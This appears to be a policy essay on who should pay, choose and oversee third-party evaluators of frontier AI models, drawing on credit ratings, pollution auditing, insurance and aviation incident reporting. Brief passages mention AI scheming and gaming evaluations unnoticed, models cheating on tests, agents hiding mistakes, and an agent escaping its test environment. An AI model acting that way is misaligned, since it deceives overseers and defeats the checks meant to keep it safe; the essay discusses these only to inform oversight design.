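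Suppose six evaluators test a dangerous model, and each has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If the developer controls the results and needs to show only one pass, the model gets through 88% of the time when the evaluators' errors are independent. It still gets through 80% of the time when a blind spot shared by all six accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points. If an independent body receives all six results and blocks release after any failure, those figures fall to about 0.07% and 10%.

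In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro did not assume that rating agencies are honest. An agency in their model can inflate a rating to win a fee, but it risks losing future business if the security fails. Inflating ratings is most profitable in a boom, when many investors trust ratings and few securities fail. Adding a second agency can make the market less efficient, because issuers can then shop for the better rating. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro recommended making issuers pay before they see a rating and publishing every rating an agency produces.

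Reputation may not be enough to keep an AI evaluator honest. In a simple example, an evaluator earns 2 by passing a dangerous model, because a developer that expects a fail would hire someone else. If the lenient pass comes to light, the evaluator loses all its future business. Two evaluators that share future business worth 20 have 10 each to lose, so each stays honest only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. With five evaluators, each has 4 to lose, and the chance has to be above 50%. Accidents alone would seldom make exposure that likely, particularly if the danger is a rare catastrophe.

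### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies used to charge investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for the bonds where S&P had most to gain from generous ratings.

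By the 2000s banks were paying agencies to rate securities built from thousands of home loans. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could try another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

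Payment was only one cause. The agencies' models relied on data from years of rising house prices, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. Regulations also required banks and pension funds to hold highly rated securities, so they wanted high ratings almost as much as the issuers did. An AI company that needs a certificate before it can buy a model for its products could care just as little whether the model deserves it.

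Competition seems to do harm when evaluators compete for the favour of the company they rate, but to help when the new competitor is paid by someone else. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that S&P's and Moody's credit ratings became higher and less accurate as Fitch, a third agency that also charged issuers, gained market share. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues, examined about 28 million car emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more local competitors were more lenient. By contrast, Han Xia found in 2014 that the quality of S&P's ratings of a company improved after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to rate that company.

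In 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken to have a board, rather than the issuer, choose the rating agency for each complex security. The final law only asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when the audited party can no longer choose its auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its most polluting plants have to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Under the ordinary rules, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

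Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half to be audited under new rules, and the rest carried on as before. Under the new rules:

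- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit
- independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings
- in the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeats.

The researchers took their own measurements at plants in both groups to check the auditors' reports. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the researchers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many were falsified.

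Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Many worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and the same firm would report truthfully on one plant and falsely on another. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' honesty. The plants also responded, cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The fall was modest, but it came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

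Every plant in the treated group got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat readings together, and only the accuracy bonus started later. The trial therefore can't show which change mattered, and the answer would affect how an AI evaluator should be designed. If the repeat readings produced most of the improvement, developers could go on hiring their own evaluators as long as someone retested a sample of models. If random assignment and central payment produced most of it, retesting would leave much of the problem in place. The generous fee might also account for part of the effect, since an auditor who is paid too little for a real audit will make up the numbers no matter who pays.

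Two differences make the result harder to apply to AI. First, a second visit can roughly confirm a chimney's true emission level, whereas two honest evaluators may disagree about what a model's test results mean. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. A retest that contradicts the first verdict is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty, and a supervisor would have to look for a pattern over many models. Second, the Gujarat regulator could shut plants down, so a truthful report had consequences. The regulator made random assignment part of its ordinary rules in 2015.

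### Competing verifiers

Several American legislatures have nevertheless chosen a market of evaluators that developers hire. The idea owes most to Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, who calls it "regulatory markets". A government sets an outcome, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Developers must hire one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcome. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned a related proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball into model legislation, in which the licensed firms are called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

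The case for this arrangement is that private specialists know the technology better than civil servants do and can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. Weil objects that it combines the weaknesses of private and government oversight. Developers will look for the most lenient IVO, and to stop them, the government needs officials who can second-guess the IVOs' technical judgments, but a government with such officials would need IVOs much less.

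He is right about the incentive but probably overstates the expertise needed. Checking an evaluator can be easier than doing its job. A supervisor could give an IVO a model with a known danger planted in it, much as forensic laboratories slip test samples into routine work, a practice that Kalkar and colleagues recommend. It could also retest a sample of models, as in the Gujarat trial. In the example of two evaluators with 10 each to lose, if a retest detects 70% of dangers, the supervisor has to retest at least 29% of models to keep them honest. With five evaluators, the figure is 71%. If the supervisor also assigned the evaluators, leniency would no longer win business, and a much lower retest rate would be enough.

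The laws passed or proposed by the autumn of 2026 mostly leave out assignment:

| Measure | Status | Who must be evaluated | Rules for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill introduced in July 2026 | The largest frontier developers, every six months | The Commerce Department licenses it; the developer hires it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Must be competent and financially independent |
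| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Nobody; the pilot is voluntary | One of up to five IVOs the state approves |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Nobody | The state designates it; the client may pay it |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | Nobody | Must register by 2029 to sell audits of compliance with state law |

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to PolicyRisk, a "large" developer is one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Only very large developers would need an IVO. An earlier discussion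 draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have made IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would have removed one of the few ways an evaluator could lose money by being careless.

Of the enacted laws, only Illinois's requires developers to be audited. Kalkar and colleagues report that the law requires auditors to be financially independent of frontier companies but names no authority to approve them. If an audit fee counts as financial dependence, someone other than the developer has to pay, and the state has not yet arranged for that.

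Connecticut's pilot is voluntary. A company with a certificate from an approved IVO can use it as supporting evidence if someone sues, though the certificate doesn't make the company immune. This gives developers a reason to seek a certificate, and to prefer an IVO that grants one easily.

California's SB 813 passed, according to the legislature's record reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), although Weil wrote at the end of July that it had failed. The governor approved it on 9 September, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and it became Chapter 179 of the year's statutes. Weil was also describing an earlier, stronger version, under which courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final text omits that presumption, so an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it.

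The surviving provisions are fairly modest. By January 2028 a state agency has to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, but no developer has to hire one. An IVO may charge clients reasonable market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying extra for a favorable result, but an IVO could still want to please a client that might hire it again.

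The governor signed AB 1405 the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state AI law from 2029, and a public registry will let people report misconduct. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, but can give the client a favorable report and seek a job there as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

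### One body or several

A single shared body stops developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, since a developer that fails has nowhere else to go. But like the monopoly certifier in Lizzeri's model, it may gain by disclosing little of what it learns, and no other evaluator is there to notice its mistakes. Competing independent verification organizations (IVOs) have more reason to disclose their findings and can notice each other's mistakes, but developers can shop among them.

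A shared body could still allow competition by choosing the evaluators and contracting out the evaluations to them. They would then compete to satisfy the body, which wants accurate results, rather than the developer, which wants favourable ones. Evaluators could also specialise. Kalkar and colleagues propose licensing each IVO only for defined kinds of work, so a firm licensed to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess cyberattack capabilities.

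In their design, evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the access they need. A committee rejects technically inadequate bids before comparing prices. A developer can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement. The evaluator is paid for completing agreed stages of the work, and never more for finding more faults, because that would bias it toward finding them. If the developer withholds information, the evaluator can report "insufficient evidence" as its finding. Without that option, a developer could get a clean report by showing the evaluator very little.

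This system would need an accreditor, a fund, a standards committee and an arbitrator, most of which do not exist. The world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations, so there may be just one or two qualified bidders for a difficult job. In the short run a shared body would probably have to do some of the testing itself.

### Evaluators who answer to insurers

Weil would keep private evaluators but have them work for insurers instead of developers. He proposes that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Developers could still shop for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that misjudges a developer's risk and charges too little loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire good evaluators and listen to them.

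Weil's first example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods and puts its mark on billions of them. Supporters of IVOs often cite it as a successful private certifier. Weil replies that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted to know whether new electrical equipment would burn down the buildings they covered, and that it built its reputation while it answered to them. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and he thinks this still works because the people who buy electrical goods are usually the ones who would be hurt by a fault. The German inspection associations known as TÜV have a similar origin. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that more than 20 businessmen formed an association to inspect and insure boilers after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865.

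The second example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. Among other things, it rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Car buyers have little reason to demand this protection because it benefits other people, but insurers have a reason because they pay the claims. This example is closer to frontier AI than the toaster example is, because frontier AI can also harm people who did not choose to use it.

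Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole developer, and a major change, such as a new training run or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a new assessment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more. He argues that none of this requires officials to judge models themselves, although they could hardly choose a sensible minimum without some idea of how much harm a model could do. He answers the objection that nobody has data on AI disasters by citing satellite launches and nuclear reactors, which insurers covered before they had a record of satellite losses or meltdowns.

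He concedes that the plan does not work for the largest disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. A safeguard that cost $50 million and halved the risk would save the public $500 million a year but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would not insist on it and would be little better than a paid auditor for dangers of this size.

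Weil suggests several partial remedies. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Every developer might owe a share of the damage that any one of them caused, as US nuclear operators do. If five developers each owed $50 billion in the example, the money at stake would rise to $260 billion, about a quarter of the damage. Courts could award punitive damages for near misses, and public oversight would cover what the premium does not. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as secure testing environments, are largely the same ones that prevent catastrophes. This is plausible for escapes like the Hugging Face attack but less so for biological weapons, where an insurer might see no claims until one large enough to bankrupt it.

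The 2008 crisis also shows that insurers can misjudge risk even when their own capital is at stake. The insurer AIG sold protection on many of the mortgage securities that the rating agencies had overrated, and it underpriced the risk so badly that the US government committed about $182 billion to its rescue. Weil accepts that bearing risk is not enough and calls for capital rules, which AIG's contracts had largely escaped because regulators did not treat them as insurance.

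### Evaluators inside the companies

While legislators debated who should hire evaluators, developers began to hire them. Amodei's pledge in September 2026 to give outsiders the continuing access of an employee drew public support from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of several organisations that might get the work. The letter sets five conditions:

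1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to their findings.
2. Each company embeds several evaluators with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may only remove sensitive details, within a time limit.
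4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding survives such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, announced on the day the letter appeared, is hard to reconcile with the first condition. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a partnership in which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's Claude models and sell services built on them. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and overlooked the company's fraud until it collapsed in 2001. Nothing suggests that Accenture would do the same, but the public cannot rule it out, and hiring an outside firm was meant to remove that doubt.

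OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators come closer to meeting the second condition, and METR, one of the four, takes no payment from AI companies. The third condition has caused more trouble. Kalkar and colleagues report that by October evaluators and developers disagreed about what could be published, and that Anthropic had promised only "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which leaves Anthropic to decide how much is enough. The known agreements do not include the guaranteed funding that the fourth condition requires.

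An embedded evaluator who spends months in a developer's office learns things that no visitor could, but may also come to see the risks as the developer's staff do. Better contracts would not prevent this. Kalkar and colleagues regard the growing preference for embedded evaluators as an early sign of capture. Rotating the evaluators would help, but it would sacrifice some of the knowledge that embedding is meant to provide.

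If readers can't tell a deep examination from a shallow one, a developer can advertise a shallow one as deep. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which is the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, soon, the second for the most advanced. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

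The levels partly address the problem of Lizzeri's uninformative certificate, because a buyer can use them to judge how much assurance a pass provides. They also show a limit of the 2026 arrangements, since even a perfectly independent evaluator working at the second level could not rule out that a developer had hidden something.

### Four ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. On their figures, each leading company would pay $10 million to $50 million a year. Five companies would raise $50 million to $250 million, compared with roughly $55 million for the salaries of 300 specialists. The money would therefore be adequate, but capital spending is an odd basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computers spends little capital and would pay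 little, however dangerous its models. Kalkar and colleagues would instead base the fee on the work that a developer's models require.

| Funding | Who chooses the evaluator | Who loses money if a dangerous model passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The developer | The evaluator, if anyone finds out | The developer can shop around |
| Pooled levy | The fund | The evaluator, if a retest exposes it | Developers may influence the fund |
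| Public money | The government | Nobody directly | Low pay, budget cuts and political pressure |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, up to its capital | Catastrophes beyond that capital |

The direct fee is the quickest to arrange and needs no new law, which is presumably why it is the most common. It is acceptable for finding faults that the developer wants to fix, but it is the worst of the four for producing a verdict that outsiders are supposed to believe.

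Public money frees the evaluator from the developers' influence but exposes it to the government's, as the recent history of CAISI illustrates. The great advantage of public money is that it can pay for tests of dangers that no customer or insurer has a reason to care about. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry, and keeps the committees that review its research separate from both.

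A pooled levy is closest to what worked in Gujarat, and on the evidence it is the best basis for a shared body, though it does not eliminate industry influence. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their products, and in return the reviewers accept deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. Developers that negotiated an AI levy would presumably ask for deadlines too, and a body with 30 days to test a model would face the same pressure to finish as the deadline approached.

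The levy also has to be compulsory, or a developer can stop paying after a bad result. Legislation would settle this, but developers that want people to trust their evaluator sooner can pay several years of fees in advance. When Meta created its Oversight Board to rule on disputes about what people may post, it put $130 million, enough for about six years, into a trust and could not take the money back. The board still depends on Meta to refill the trust, so this protects its independence only for a while. Even so, a developer that had paid six years of fees in advance could not threaten to withhold them if its model failed an evaluation.

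## What developers will tell a shared body

Paying an evaluator six years of fees in advance stops a developer from punishing it through its budget, but doesn't oblige the developer to show it anything. A tester who can only type questions into the finished product sees what any customer sees. Testers want a version without safeguards so they can measure what the model could do if misused. They also need to know how the developer trained the model to work out why it behaves as it does, and only the developer has records of accidents that happened during training. Kalkar and colleagues call this "upstream information". They borrow the phrase "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" to describe an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show.

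The cost of disclosure depends on what gets out and who obtains it:

| Disclosure | What an evaluator learns | What the developer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | How the model works inside | The whole product, which a thief could run without safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do at its most dangerous | Control of that version, if it leaks |
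| Training methods and data | Why the model behaves as it does, and whether it has seen the tests before | Its technical lead; lawsuits over the data |
| Records of the model's reasoning | Whether it cheats or conceals things | Material that rivals could use to train their own models |
| Incident records | How safeguards fail in practice | Customers, lawsuits, trouble with regulators |
| Release plans | How long there is to test | The advantage of surprise |

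Courts and regulators can harm a developer as much as its rivals can. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. On 26 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company was pitching its share sale to investors that day. A company that faces an investigation while seeking investors has more reason than usual to record fewer incidents.

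Few evaluations need a copy of the weights, because testers can run their experiments on the developer's own computers. Training details and incident records are harder to do without. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article on AI regulators, developers currently grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. An evaluator that asks for too much therefore risks the hold-up over access that a shared body is supposed to prevent.

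### A recipient that competes with nobody

Suppose a developer discovers that a new way of training AI agents makes them hide their mistakes. Telling a rival about the fault would also reveal the training method, but if the developer keeps quiet, four other developers may adopt the same method. The developer risks less by telling a shared body that sells no models, because the body can't profit from the method. If a second developer reports similar trouble, the body may realise that the method is at fault, which neither company could have established alone. It can then warn all five developers without naming the two that reported.

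Pooling reports can greatly increase the chance of learning about a fault. If each of five developers has a 20% chance of noticing a given fault in a year, and all five report what they notice, the shared body has a 67% chance of learning about it. If only two of them are candid, that falls to 36%.

Each developer also benefits from its rivals' reports whether or not it makes any, so it may be tempted not to report. The body could send warnings only to developers that report, but that would withhold safety warnings from the company most likely to need them. A duty to report would be better, though its effect would depend on the means of catching developers that ignore it.

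Anonymity is also hard to preserve when there are five developers. The four that receive a warning can each rule themselves out, and technical details may point to one company. The body could instead ask all five, including the one that made the report, to run a particular test, so that nobody could tell from the request who had prompted it. The developers would still learn that there was something to look for. That matters little if the test is for a weakness in a safeguard, but if it is for a new capability, rivals could infer that someone's model may already have it.

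### The proposal of 2024

In May 2024 leading developers promised to share details too sensitive for publication with "trusted actors", but did not settle which details they would share, when or with whom. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposed to fill those gaps. Pistillo and Stix, then at Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour, found that developers typically disclosed dangerous capabilities on the day of release or later. For example, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o almost three months after releasing the model.

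They wanted developers to report early signs of danger instead. They argued that a dangerous capability depends on simpler ones, which they called precursory capabilities. Their example was scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The system must first be able to reason about itself, then to understand that others oversee it, and finally to game evaluations unnoticed. A developer would report each of these abilities when its own tests first detected it, before release.

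The national AI safety institutes would receive the reports. They employed technical experts, did not compete with developers and, in most countries, had no power to punish them. An institute would protect a report more strictly the closer the report came to a real danger, and would alert foreign institutes that could protect the information. The British institute had already shared its test results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American one.

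The scheme depends on capabilities arriving in a known order, slowly enough for someone to report each step, but a single training run might produce several at once. It also depends on a neutral institute with enough staff to read the reports, and by late 2026 the American one had trouble with both neutrality and staffing. The Commerce Department, which houses it, also administers most US export controls, and Washington used such controls to freeze Anthropic's models in June. A developer could reasonably wonder whether the testers would keep its information confidential.

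Developers have shared more safety information since 2024, but through separate channels. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Developers also give government testing partners access under voluntary agreements.

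METR is probably the closest thing to a neutral recipient. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI have given it access to their systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of what its agents had done. But METR learns what each company agrees to show it, and no joint mandate requires the others to disclose as much as OpenAI did.

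### Why a powerful body hears less

Pistillo and Stix expected developers to tell institutes without regulatory powers things they would not tell a regulator. They have a point, since developers are unlikely to volunteer evidence to an office that will use it against them. But a lack of regulatory power is not enough to make developers share everything. The British institute has never had the power to block a release, and companies still keep the details of their training methods from its researchers.

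Suppose a developer finds a fault and can report it or keep quiet. Reporting brings technical help worth 1. If the body can only advise, a developer that reports loses perhaps 0.5 from the risk of a leak, so it reports. If the body can delay the release, fine the developer and publish the reason, a developer that reports loses 10. One that keeps quiet loses the same 10 plus a penalty for hiding the fault if the body finds it anyway, and nothing if the body doesn't.

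Suppose the body has a chance *q* of finding the fault, and the penalty for hiding it is *F*. The developer then reports only if *q*(10 + *F*) is more than 9. If half of the 10 is the time needed to fix the fault and half is fines and bad publicity, the body could waive the second half for a developer that comes forward. *q*(10 + *F*) would then only have to be more than 4.

| Kind of fault | Chance that the body finds it unaided | Penalty needed for honesty | Penalty needed with leniency |
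|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that shows up in tests | 70% | 2.9 | None |
| An incident on the developer's own network | 30% | 20 | 3.3 |
| Something only a few employees know | 10% | 80 | 30 |

A body with the power to block a release can therefore expect honest answers about anything its own tests would probably reveal. It will hear much less about incidents inside the company unless it is lenient or has staff there to notice them. Neither leniency nor any penalty a government is likely to impose would be enough to get honest answers about the last row.

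Pistillo and Stix cite two precedents for leniency in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives part of the fine for companies that disclose their own violations, and the European Union gives complete immunity to the first cartel member to provide enough evidence against the cartel. The cartel rule works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that is the only one to know about its accident has no such fear, so the environmental rule is the closer comparison.

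### How pilots confess

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme the next year, and found that pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA had aeronautics experts but no authority over pilots, so it took over the reports in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

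Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes and hazards to NASA. NASA's analysts may phone them with questions before removing names and other identifying details. Under its own rules, the FAA cannot use these reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime.

The FAA may still learn of the mistake in some other way, such as from radar. It can then record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets several conditions:

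- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days
- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. When a report describes something dangerous, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

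The reports can't show how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary and people have more reason to report a mistake if they think the FAA noticed it. NASA doesn't verify most reports and can't order anyone to act on them. Pilots had told NASA about close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National airport for years before January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there, killing 67 people.

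Under equivalent rules for AI, OpenAI would get no protection for reporting the attack on Hugging Face, because it would count as an accident. A developer that knowingly released a model that had failed a test would get no protection either. The rules would protect developers who report near misses, such as an agent that found a way out of its test environment before staff shut it down. Near misses are more useful to collect because there are more of them and the public usually hears about accidents anyway.

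Confidential reporting works for pilots partly because there are so many of them. It is easy to disguise the source of one report among 100,000, but hard when only five developers could have made it. Pilots also report mistakes that are already over, whereas a developer may be reporting a fault in a model it plans to release next week.

### Separating confession from the verdict

A single AI body could not easily both collect confidential reports and judge releases, because developers would consider how anything they confided might affect their next release decision. Separate organisations could divide the work, as NASA and the FAA do. A small reporting office would receive reports of near misses and have no say over releases. An evaluation body would decide on releases, or advise a government on them, using its own tests and whatever the law required developers to disclose. The reporting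 office would need good analysts but little computing power, so it would not take many people from a field that is short of testers.

Pistillo and Stix suggested that the EU's AI Office, which both studies AI safety and enforces the AI Act, could set up a firewall between the two units responsible. It would resemble the secrecy rules of the EU's securities regulator, which let staff pass on information only in summaries that do not identify a company. A firewall would cost less than a second organisation, but developers would have to trust a director who is in charge of both units, and they may prefer not to.

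Kalkar and colleagues propose the opposite. The company and the body that supervises evaluators receive the full record of an evaluation, while the public gets a short formal statement of the result and its limits. Policymakers, standards-setting organisations and the institutions that certify or validate evaluations get anonymous findings drawn from many evaluations. If a fault needs correcting, the relevant regulator or court also gets the full record, including any secrets. If a developer refuses to hand something over, an arbitrator decides whether it must. These rules are sensible for reaching a verdict, because the evaluator can demand evidence instead of relying on goodwill, but developers would be unwise to volunteer a near miss under them.

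Separating the reporting office from the evaluation body creates a problem if the office learns of a serious fault in a model that the body is about to pass. People may come to harm if the office keeps the secret, but developers will stop confiding in it if it doesn't. A partial solution, suggested by NASA's exceptions for crimes and accidents, is to announce in advance that confidentiality ends when a danger is continuing and the developer will not deal with it. When that exception doesn't apply, the office could ask the evaluation body to add a test for the fault and run it on every developer's model. If the test was good enough, the body would then find the fault itself. The developer might guess what had happened, but it would have had time to fix the fault first, which was the purpose of the report.

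### Who else might read the files

The Council on Foreign Relations article warned that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If each of five developers has a 5% chance a year of losing its secrets, and a shared body that holds copies of everything has the same chance, each developer's risk nearly doubles, to 9.75%. The risk that all five lose their secrets in the same year rises from practically zero to 5%.

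The body can best protect developers' information by holding less of it. Its staff could test models on the developers' own computers, or in what Kalkar and colleagues call data vaults, controlled environments that restrict copying. Someone who broke into the body's systems would then find no model weights. The body would still hold its findings, which might include working methods for getting past each company's safeguards, so it should delete those once the developer has fixed the fault. Even these measures require a security team that small evaluators lack. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), though donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August.

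Governments may also want to keep the findings secret. US rules let officials classify information about the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, if the government controls that information. A shared body that worked with federal agencies on such tests, as Hassabis's would, might be unable to tell a developer's engineers what was wrong with their own model, or share anything with its foreign members. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, too much secrecy would turn the body into an outpost of the intelligence agencies, while too little protection might leave dangerous capabilities unexamined until an adversary found them.

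Pistillo and Stix offer two partial remedies. The first is to give selected employees of each developer security clearances. The second is the "tearline", a section of a secret report that intelligence agencies can share with partners because it gives the substance without the sources or methods. A tearline might say that a model helps with one stage of making a toxin and that the developer should block such requests, without repeating the answers that alarmed the testers. The developer would then know enough to fix the problem, but the public would have to take the finding on trust.

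Sharing through a middleman can also break competition law. In 2015 a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised price-fixing among book publishers, who had coordinated through their separate dealings with Apple. A body that told each developer when the others planned to release would invite the same accusation. Warning developers about a weakness in a safeguard carries much less legal risk. The US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern. Developers can ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they start, and probably should, because a body that knows everyone's release dates has to show that it keeps them confidential.

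An evaluator's promise of confidentiality does not prevent a government from subpoenaing its records. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026), published by Semafor on 30 September, named METR alongside the two developers as a subject of the FTC's investigation. Two weeks later the commission confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. They covered safety incidents and safeguards, among other things, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and a source told Axios that third-party organisations would receive subpoenas later. The confirmed subpoenas went to the developers, so METR's inclusion in the investigation rests on Semafor's reporting. Even the possibility that an evaluator will be subpoenaed gives a developer's lawyers a reason to limit what the evaluator sees.

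Congress could protect the body's files, as it did in 2005 for the reports of medical errors that US hospitals make to patient safety organisations. People who sue a hospital generally can't obtain those reports, but they can still obtain the patient's medical record. A similar law for AI would protect what a developer told the body, while courts and regulators could still obtain the developer's own logs. Until such a law exists, the body can routinely remove identifying details soon after a report arrives, as NASA does with aviation safety reports. It would need to start doing this before any investigation began, because destroying the details afterwards could be a crime.

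### What employees may tell evaluators

A company discloses information through its staff, who may have more to lose than the company does. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CNBC reported that Balesni and Korbak both said they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

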